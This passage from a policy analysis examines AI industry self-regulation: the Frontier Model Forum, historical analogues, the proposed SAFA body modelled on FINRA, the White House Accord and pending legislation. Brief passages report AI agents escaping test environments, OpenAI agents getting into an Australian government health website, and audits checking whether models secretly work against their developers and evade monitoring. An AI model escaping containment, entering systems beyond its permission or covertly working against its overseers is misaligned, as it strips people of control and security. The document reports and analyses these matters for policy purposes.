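Unlike the Council's members, the Forum's members say openly that their products could be dangerous, and most AI Safety Fund grants go to research on those dangers. But a member could use the work of either body in a similar way. The Forum often points out, correctly, that the science of AI testing is immature, and a company could cite that as a reason to wait.

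### The chemical industry

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the end of the 1990s it had never done so.

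King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and sector.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but the pace of improvement increased after 1990 mainly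 among non-members.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let firms benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work it required. They also noted that the industry had set out to protect its reputation, which an association can do by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began, so members benefited whether or not the people living near their plants did.

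Later research is less bleak. Economists tried to correct for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001 but reduced its accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, the Forum's members are likely to cooperate well on jailbreaks that embarrass them all, and less well on risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

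From 2005, the chemical association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants, reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Outside audits may achieve little if companies that do badly face few consequences.

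### Nuclear power and car exhaust

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The industry pays for it and it keeps most of its plant assessments confidential, two features on which it looks worse than Responsible Care. But according to King and Lenox, the scholar Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

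The most likely explanation is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the Institute had twice given the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. The Forum has even fewer members, but they compete fiercely. Rees's verdict comes from a detailed case study, and much else changed after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much the Institute contributed to the improvement.

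Andrew King later drew a similar lesson from several industries in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, along with clear and impartial checks. The certification studies suggest that the checks need to be backed by that threat.

The Health Effects Institute is a better comparison for the Forum's research grants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car makers set it up in 1980 to study air pollution, and they have traditionally split its core budget about evenly. Its directors are independent of both, and it publishes its results whether or not the sponsors like them.

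The Institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s, when industry groups disputed two large studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. The EPA had used the studies to justify tighter limits. The Institute arranged for independent researchers to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 it reported that the main findings held up, which strengthened the case for regulating the car makers that had helped pay for the work.

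Outside money and the freedom to publish both mattered. It also mattered that the two funders were often opponents, because each would have objected if the other had interfered. The Forum's six funders are rivals too, but their interests align when a government proposes new duties for developers.

### Which of these features does the Forum have?

| Body | Penalties for members | Money from outside the industry | Government power behind it | Freedom to publish | Outcome |
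|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | None | None | Very little | Yes, for ordinary grants | Helped delay action on smoking |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Expulsion, but never used | None | None enforcing the codes | Emissions public by law | Members' emissions fell no faster |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Peer pressure and referral to the regulator | None | Strong | Little | Credited with safer plants |
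| Health Effects Institute | Not relevant to a research funder | About half | The EPA uses its research | Strong | Confirmed findings that industry disputed |
| Frontier Model Forum | None published | Only in the AI Safety Fund | Limited | Encouraged for grantees, but the contracts are not public | Unclear |

The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it and control its board, so its formal structure is closest to that of Responsible Care. Outsiders, however, have much less data for checking on the Forum's members. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions. Nothing comparable exists for jailbreaks or near misses at AI companies.

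Governments are starting to fill one of the gaps. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework, and the EU has binding rules for the most powerful models. Neither enforces the Forum's guidance, but a member that ignores its own published promises now risks a legal penalty as well as embarrassment.

### Do members behave differently from other developers?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. It scored five of the Forum's six members. Microsoft declined to take part.

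Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta about 30. The members averaged roughly 38, slightly below the other eight developers' average of about 42. But three business-focused companies, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), raise the non-members' average, which would be about 21 without them. xAI, the most obvious American rival outside the Forum, scored 14.

The overall score also hides a pattern. These averages come from the scores that Wan and colleagues published for each topic:

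| Topic | Five Forum members | Eight other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 40% | 28% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 52% | 28% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 23% | 36% |
| Computing power | 9% | 36% |

Members disclose more than non-members about risks and safeguards, the subjects closest to the Forum's work, and much less about data and computing. This could mean that the Forum encourages openness about safety, but a simpler explanation is that large developers have big safety teams with results to report, as well as copyright lawsuits and expensive computing plans to keep quiet about.

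Members' practices are similar, too. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Similarity is also a poor sign of coordination, because Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88 indicators without belonging to the Forum, while Meta, a member, matched no other member on more than 68.

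#### Changes over time

The members' scores all fell between 2024 and 2025: Amazon's by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Companies caused some of the fall, since Wan and colleagues found them withholding information they had once released. But the researchers had also made the test harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to the companies.

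Amazon and Meta are the closest thing to a before-and-after test, because they joined the Forum in May 2024, the same month as the previous edition. Over the following year, Amazon's score barely changed and Meta's fell by roughly half. If membership had any effect, it was not the same for both companies.

Members scored much higher than non-members in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the four members averaged 2.07 and the five non-members 0.64. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The best non-member, the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 0.88. The experts did not grade two other members, Amazon and Microsoft.

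Members' grades also fell less often than non-members' after the previous edition in December 2025. Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's fell, and the other two members' grades stayed the same. Three of the four non-members with an earlier grade got a lower one.

However, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four members have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to certain danger levels. These pledges were among their most important, and some members made them depend on what competitors do. The Forum's work on frontier AI frameworks did not prevent this, though nobody can say whether the members would have retreated further without it.

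#### Why the scores cannot show what the Forum does

The Forum admits only companies that can already show a record of safety work, so we would expect its members to score well even if joining changed nothing. They are also large American firms under pressure from the same politicians, customers and journalists, while several of the non-members are Chinese or European. A fair comparison isn't possible because no company much like Anthropic has stayed outside the Forum.

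Which firms choose to join an industry programme can make it look better or worse than it is. In the chemical industry the dirtier firms joined, so a simple comparison of members with non-members made the programme look worse than it was. The same comparison would probably make the Forum look better than it is.

### Criticisms and defences

When the founders announced the Forum in 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, saw the companies' reassurances as an attempt to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. If that was the aim, it has had limited success, because California, New York and the EU have all since passed laws on frontier models. But voluntary promises can delay a law without defeating it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments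 have built a durable replacement. Bender's objection looks stronger now than in 2023 because companies have withdrawn some of the promises that were meant to make regulation less urgent.

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey warned at the same time about regulatory capture and called for independent oversight of AI. The Forum can fairly reply that it has repeatedly asked the US government to invest in its own testing and to work with foreign testing bodies, which an industry that wanted officials to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. But the Forum has asked for government expertise much more readily than for government powers, and experts who cannot demand access to a model still depend on its developer to grant it.

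Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, criticized the companies, saying they had backed away from earlier commitments to release systems only with appropriate safety measures and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Forum cannot force members to keep their promises, and it deserves some credit for publishing the conditions members attach to them. But describing each retreat neutrally can make it seem normal.

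The best defence of the Forum is that much of its work, such as the laboratory trial with novices, would not exist without the companies. This is a good argument for the companies' cooperation but a weaker one for their control of the money, because a company can also pay for research through a body it does not run, as OpenAI does in Britain.

Another defence is that the members need accurate tests for their own decisions. This argument is convincing for the tests but much weaker for the thresholds, because a developer that knows exactly how dangerous its model is may still prefer a lenient definition of acceptable risk.

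### What would reduce the dependence

Mixed funding has the most evidence behind it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. The second figure is still high, and mixed funding might not have caused the difference, because companies may pay the full cost of trials of their most promising products. An outside funder would probably do most good if it paid a large share and had different interests from the companies, as the EPA does at the Health Effects Institute.

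Independent directors would help only if their votes could change decisions. If the Forum added three outsiders to its six company directors, the companies could still win any vote that required a simple majority or two-thirds, since six is two-thirds of nine. The outsiders could block a decision only if it required at least seven votes. It would be simpler to give them sole control of the AI Safety Fund and of disputes about publication, and leave the companies in charge of everything else.

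Fixed multi-year fees are already partly in place, since members commit to at least three years, but the Forum could also stagger the renewals. If two of the six commitments ended each year, only about $1 million of its $3 million annual income would be up for renewal at a time, rather than all of it at once. Staggering would protect the staff's salaries, but the same companies would still appoint the staff's bosses.

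Publication rights would be easy to grant and would mostly affect the AI Safety Fund. Its contracts could let grantees publish after, say, 90 days. The companies could use that time to fix a flaw or ask for the removal of dangerous details, but they could not change the conclusions. An outside referee could settle disagreements. Publication rights would not control which questions get funded, though. In the tobacco case, scientists were free to publish their answers to questions that did not threaten the industry. Publishing research plans in advance may not be enough either. Among the most-cited trials, those with a publicly available protocol favoured their sponsors about as often as the rest.

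Some evaluators, such as METR, have a policy of not taking payment from the developers whose models they evaluate, though METR has accepted free model access and computing credits. These evaluators don't have to fear losing a client, but they can still fear losing access, which a developer can withdraw just as easily. They would be more independent if a law or a long contract guaranteed them access. Until then, companies could at least disclose whom they pay. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to assess risks, while Google and Meta did not.

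## Could an industry body set and enforce rules for its members?

An industry body could write useful safety rules for AI companies, but without a law behind it, it would struggle to enforce them against a company willing to leave. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is the model for SAFA, can enforce its rules because federal law bars most brokers from doing business unless they are members. In early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan, and no law required companies to join it.

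### How FINRA controls brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and charges them fees. It took its present form in 2007, but its powers go back to 1938, when Congress allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

Membership was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive. The law let an association forbid its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that did not join paid the same prices as the public. Since 1983, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to join.

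FINRA writes its own rules but needs the SEC's approval for most of them. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and checks that it is consistent with federal law, which bars rules that restrict competition more than necessary. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

If a firm charged its customers hidden fees, the case might go like this:

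1. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm, as they do every one to four years depending on how risky it seems, and demand its records.
2. Enforcement staff file a complaint, unless the firm agrees to settle.
3. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides the case. It can impose a fine, order repayment, or suspend or expel the firm.
4. The firm can appeal to another FINRA panel, the National Adjudicatory Council.
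5. It can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty.
6. Finally, it can go to a federal appeals court.

The penalties can be large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA has no authority to sue for unpaid fines. FINRA can still collect from firms that want to stay in business, because a firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership and therefore its right to trade.

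### Which of these powers need a statute?

SAFA could copy most of FINRA's procedures in a contract with its members, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

| Power | What federal law gives FINRA | What SAFA could do by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Most brokers must belong | Companies could refuse to join, or resign |
| Rules | They bind the whole industry once in force | They would bind members |
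| Examinations | A firm that refuses can lose its business | Members could agree to inspections |
| Fines | A firm that does not pay can lose its business | SAFA could sue for an agreed payment |
| Expulsion | It ends most of a broker's work | The company could go on selling AI |
| Appeals | The SEC and then the courts review penalties | Members could agree to outside arbitration |

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a contract to report serious incidents to SAFA within three days and pay $10 million for every failure to do so. If OpenAI reported an incident a month late, SAFA could demand the money. OpenAI might pay to protect its reputation. It might instead argue in court that the sum was a penalty, which American courts often refuse to enforce in contracts, and then leave SAFA before the next incident.

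The threat of expulsion would be even less credible with so few members. FINRA can expel one firm out of thousands and carry on as before. If SAFA had three members paying equal fees and expelled one, it would lose a third of its income and all its influence over one of the most important developers.

Existing law could give SAFA's standards some legal force. In California, a company that promised in its frontier AI framework to follow the standards would risk a fine if it broke that promise. The company could later rewrite the framework, but it would have to do so publicly. Government departments could also decide to buy AI only from companies that SAFA's auditors had approved. That would matter much more to a developer with large public contracts than to one without them.

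### The constitutional challenge to FINRA

Giving SAFA compulsory powers would raise a constitutional problem that FINRA already faces. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control of that body.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, used this argument after FINRA tried to expel it for allegedly breaking an earlier order. FINRA used a fast procedure, and its rules allowed the expulsion to take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on this point, and that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

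The ruling was a preliminary decision about only one kind of expulsion, and it left FINRA's other powers in place, although one of the three judges would have gone further. It still creates a problem for AI safety, because a company might release a dangerous model within days, while a government review can take months. If Congress let SAFA stop a release, it would probably have to give an agency the power to review the order very quickly, or have the agency issue the order itself.

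This problem does not arise while SAFA is voluntary, because a private body that expels a member is not using government power. Antitrust law is then a bigger worry, because no agency would supervise the members' agreements.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. He wanted the US government to back the body, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would test the most powerful models before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis thought the money should "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent technical staff and a lot of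 computing power.

The White House drafted an executive order for a similar body, a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarises The Information's reporting. Stan adds that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

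On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later The Information published the details of SAFA.

Hassabis had asked for a government-supported body that would test models. By late September the companies were planning one without government oversight and had not decided whether it would do any testing.

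The working group was also discussing candidates to run SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but Wallstreetcn reports that nobody had formally contacted some of the candidates.

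Two possible scientific advisers to SAFA, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, know the subject extremely well, but the field is so small that both could have conflicts of interest. Barnes runs METR, which evaluates the companies' models, so she could end up advising on the qualifications that her own organisation would need. Christiano, whom 李 describes as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI, would have ties to a company that SAFA was supposed to hold to its standards. SAFA would need rules about conflicts of interest from its first day.

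By early December there was no sign that SAFA had opened. A claim that it formally launched in early October does not seem to be based on any announcement by the companies. It would be odd for them to launch it so quietly when they had still been discussing who should lead it within the previous two weeks.

### What SAFA would do that the Forum does not

According to The Information's sources, SAFA would have four main jobs:

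- support tests by outside evaluators before a company deploys a model;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- work out what the companies' existing voluntary safety promises require in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors and the firms they work for.

The Forum has published advice on outside assessment and arranged for its members to exchange warnings, but it does not certify auditors or judge whether a member has kept its promises. Judging whether promises were kept could be particularly useful. Frontier AI frameworks often use words like "significant" and "appropriate", and if three companies had to agree on what those words meant, they would have less room to interpret them in their own favor later.

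No report describes any enforcement powers for SAFA, so it is unclear whether it could do anything about a broken promise. The companies also do not appear to have said what SAFA's legal form would be, who would sit on its board, what it would cost or whether it would lobby. FINRA's example doesn't settle these questions. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation like the Forum, but unlike the Forum it has openly lobbied Congress. SAFA could cost far more than any safety body the companies have funded so far. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year, over 300 times the Forum's second-year income, though SAFA would have far fewer companies to oversee.

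#### Should it test models itself?

The working group disagreed about testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI unit, already tests frontier models, but some members doubted that it had the staff and money to keep up and wanted SAFA to add more tests. The group had not settled how CAISI and SAFA would divide the work.

Extra testing would probably be useful, because one evaluator can easily miss what another finds. But companies could use SAFA's tests as a substitute for CAISI's. A company unhappy with a government result could point to a better one from a body it pays for. This risk would be smaller if SAFA published its methods and gave CAISI all its results, including the bad ones.

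Doubts about CAISI's resources are also a reason to give it more. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. AI companies could pay for public testing through compulsory fees, much as drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration to review their medicines, so accepting Hassabis's point about industry money doesn't mean the industry has to run the tests.

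#### Meta and developers of open models

SAFA's first round of evaluations was not expected to cover Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write.

Some people in the industry worried that this would let three companies set the terms for competitors who had no say. A rule can hurt developers of open models without mentioning them. If SAFA required companies to watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, Anthropic could comply because people reach its models through its own servers, but the developer of an open model has no control over copies on other people's computers. The rule might be justified for a model that could help someone make a virus, but it would also remove a competitor.

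Leaving open models out of SAFA also carries a risk, because an attacker could choose one of them instead. The developers of open models therefore need a real part in writing the rules, perhaps including seats on the board. FINRA reserves board seats for small brokerage firms for a similar reason.

A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the idea. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, they thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

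### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House, a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The White House Accord, as most people call it, has more signatories than SAFA has founders, and they include two companies whose chief executives had opposed the earlier draft order. This may be because the Accord requires less joint action. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and under the Accord each company hires its own auditor and runs its own controls.

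At a meeting on 3 December the government and the companies set dates for the main steps, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
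| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, because by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the agreement "nonbinding".

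Another problem is that SAFA, which is supposed to decide what makes someone a qualified auditor, may not open until early 2027. The companies will have chosen their auditors and agreed the terms by then, so SAFA could end up approving arrangements that its own members already have.

#### What the early audits look like

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors are an example of what such terms might be. It signed them with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and presented them as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord. The assessors can see some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models from partway through training.

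Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for evidence that models are secretly working against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot demand that a finding be cut just because it is embarrassing, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

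Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. He hopes that OpenAI will treat it as a first step. The terms still seem better than those of many private audits, particularly because the assessors can publish unwelcome results. However, OpenAI negotiated the terms itself and could offer the next assessor worse ones. SAFA could usefully write a common minimum for such terms.

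Good rules would be hard to write, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal AI rules that OpenAI hosts on its website, and found that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk tests depended on methods that do not yet exist. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, similarly says that AI systems are developing faster than the ways of evaluating them. An auditor can check today whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to tell whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model. A certificate could make people more confident in the tests than they should be.

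### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. Each bill would also let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would check the developer | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
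|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised by its main sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Newly announced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

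An independent verification organisation is a private auditor with an official role. SAFA plans something similar, but under this model the government would decide who was qualified. Under the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, CAISI would have licensed these auditors, and they would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough as well as whether it had followed its own rules. A company with a weak frontier AI framework can easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its own rules.

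#### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed heavier duties on the developers that spent the most on AI. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argued that this would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. A spending threshold addresses the fear that safety rules protect large companies, because it places the heavier duties on those companies.

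The July version would also have overridden some state laws. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected that the override would take effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish. It also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Trahan answered much of this on 19 November with a revision that would keep stronger state laws, expand the role of independent verification and let federal officials order a company to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to it.

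#### The stronger bills

Senator Adam Schiff argued in September that letting technology companies regulate themselves had already failed with social media (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On 3 December he announced the MONITOR Act (release carried by Targeted News Service), which would require a licence for each advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models improved and to keep humans overseeing the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to other people.

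The Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's rules would start only after 18 months, which would be January 2029 if Congress passed it in July 2027.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so with 56 seats they would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

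### State laws and Australia's plan

States have moved faster. Illinois has passed the country's first law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The audits will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

California has considered a form of government-supervised self-regulation. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits if its model injured someone or damaged property. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

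The bill was attractive because it gave companies a reason to submit to checks without forcing them to. But certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient, and an injured person could have lost a good case because a private certifier had made a mistake. The state could have withdrawn approval from a lax certifier, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

Australia plans to make the duties compulsory. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a new regulator for frontier AI, supported by the country's AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish a safety framework and report incidents quickly. Those that failed to comply would face "significant penalties". The same day, the government released a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents got into an Australian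 government health website. It described OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan has no draft law, start date or threshold for which models it covers. A regulator in a fairly small market may also have trouble influencing decisions that companies make in California. But it could refuse those companies access to Australian customers, which SAFA could not do in any market.

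### Is self-regulation faster and better informed?

Speed is probably the best argument for SAFA. The companies could agree on a form for incident reports in a few weeks, use it, and change it when it didn't work. The audits in Illinois are more than a year away, and most of the SAFE AI Act would be further off. Incident reports would be valuable now, since several companies have had agents escape from their test environments in 2026.

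But industry cooperation can be slow. The Forum took 20 months to produce its information-sharing agreement, even though all its members stood to gain. Rules that cost one member more than another could take much longer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also find it much harder to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release than on how to report an incident.

AI companies know more than legislators about what their models can do. An independent regulator would need much of the same knowledge, and could get some of it through the embedded evaluators that the companies have accepted in principle. The experience of OpenAI's assessors should give an early idea of how much outsiders can learn this way.

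The companies' statements suggest they do not think voluntary rules are enough. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require safety tests and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts. OpenAI has also called for government standards and a regulator.

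AI companies also influence public regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, and a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast expects less resistance from the industry to federal bills that copy such laws. This gives some support to the cynical view that the companies want laws they have written themselves. Unlike an industry body's rulemaking, however, the legislative process lets opponents testify, and legislators vote publicly and can be removed by voters.

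Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under cover of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes "who writes them" and whom they protect. The word "cartel" seems too strong for a body that would write incident forms and certify auditors. It would fit better if SAFA's members could use its standards to shut competitors out of government contracts, or if only companies that had paid a large fee could vote on the standards.

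SAFA could work under a law instead of replacing one. In the United States, a voluntary council of power companies wrote reliability standards for the electricity grid for decades. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made such standards compulsory, and a federal commission put the council's successor in charge of them, subject to the commission's approval. SAFA could follow the same route if Congress wanted a private body to write the technical details. It would need directors from outside the industry, open procedures for writing standards, and an agency that could overrule it. The companies could appoint outside directors and adopt open procedures before any law required them to.
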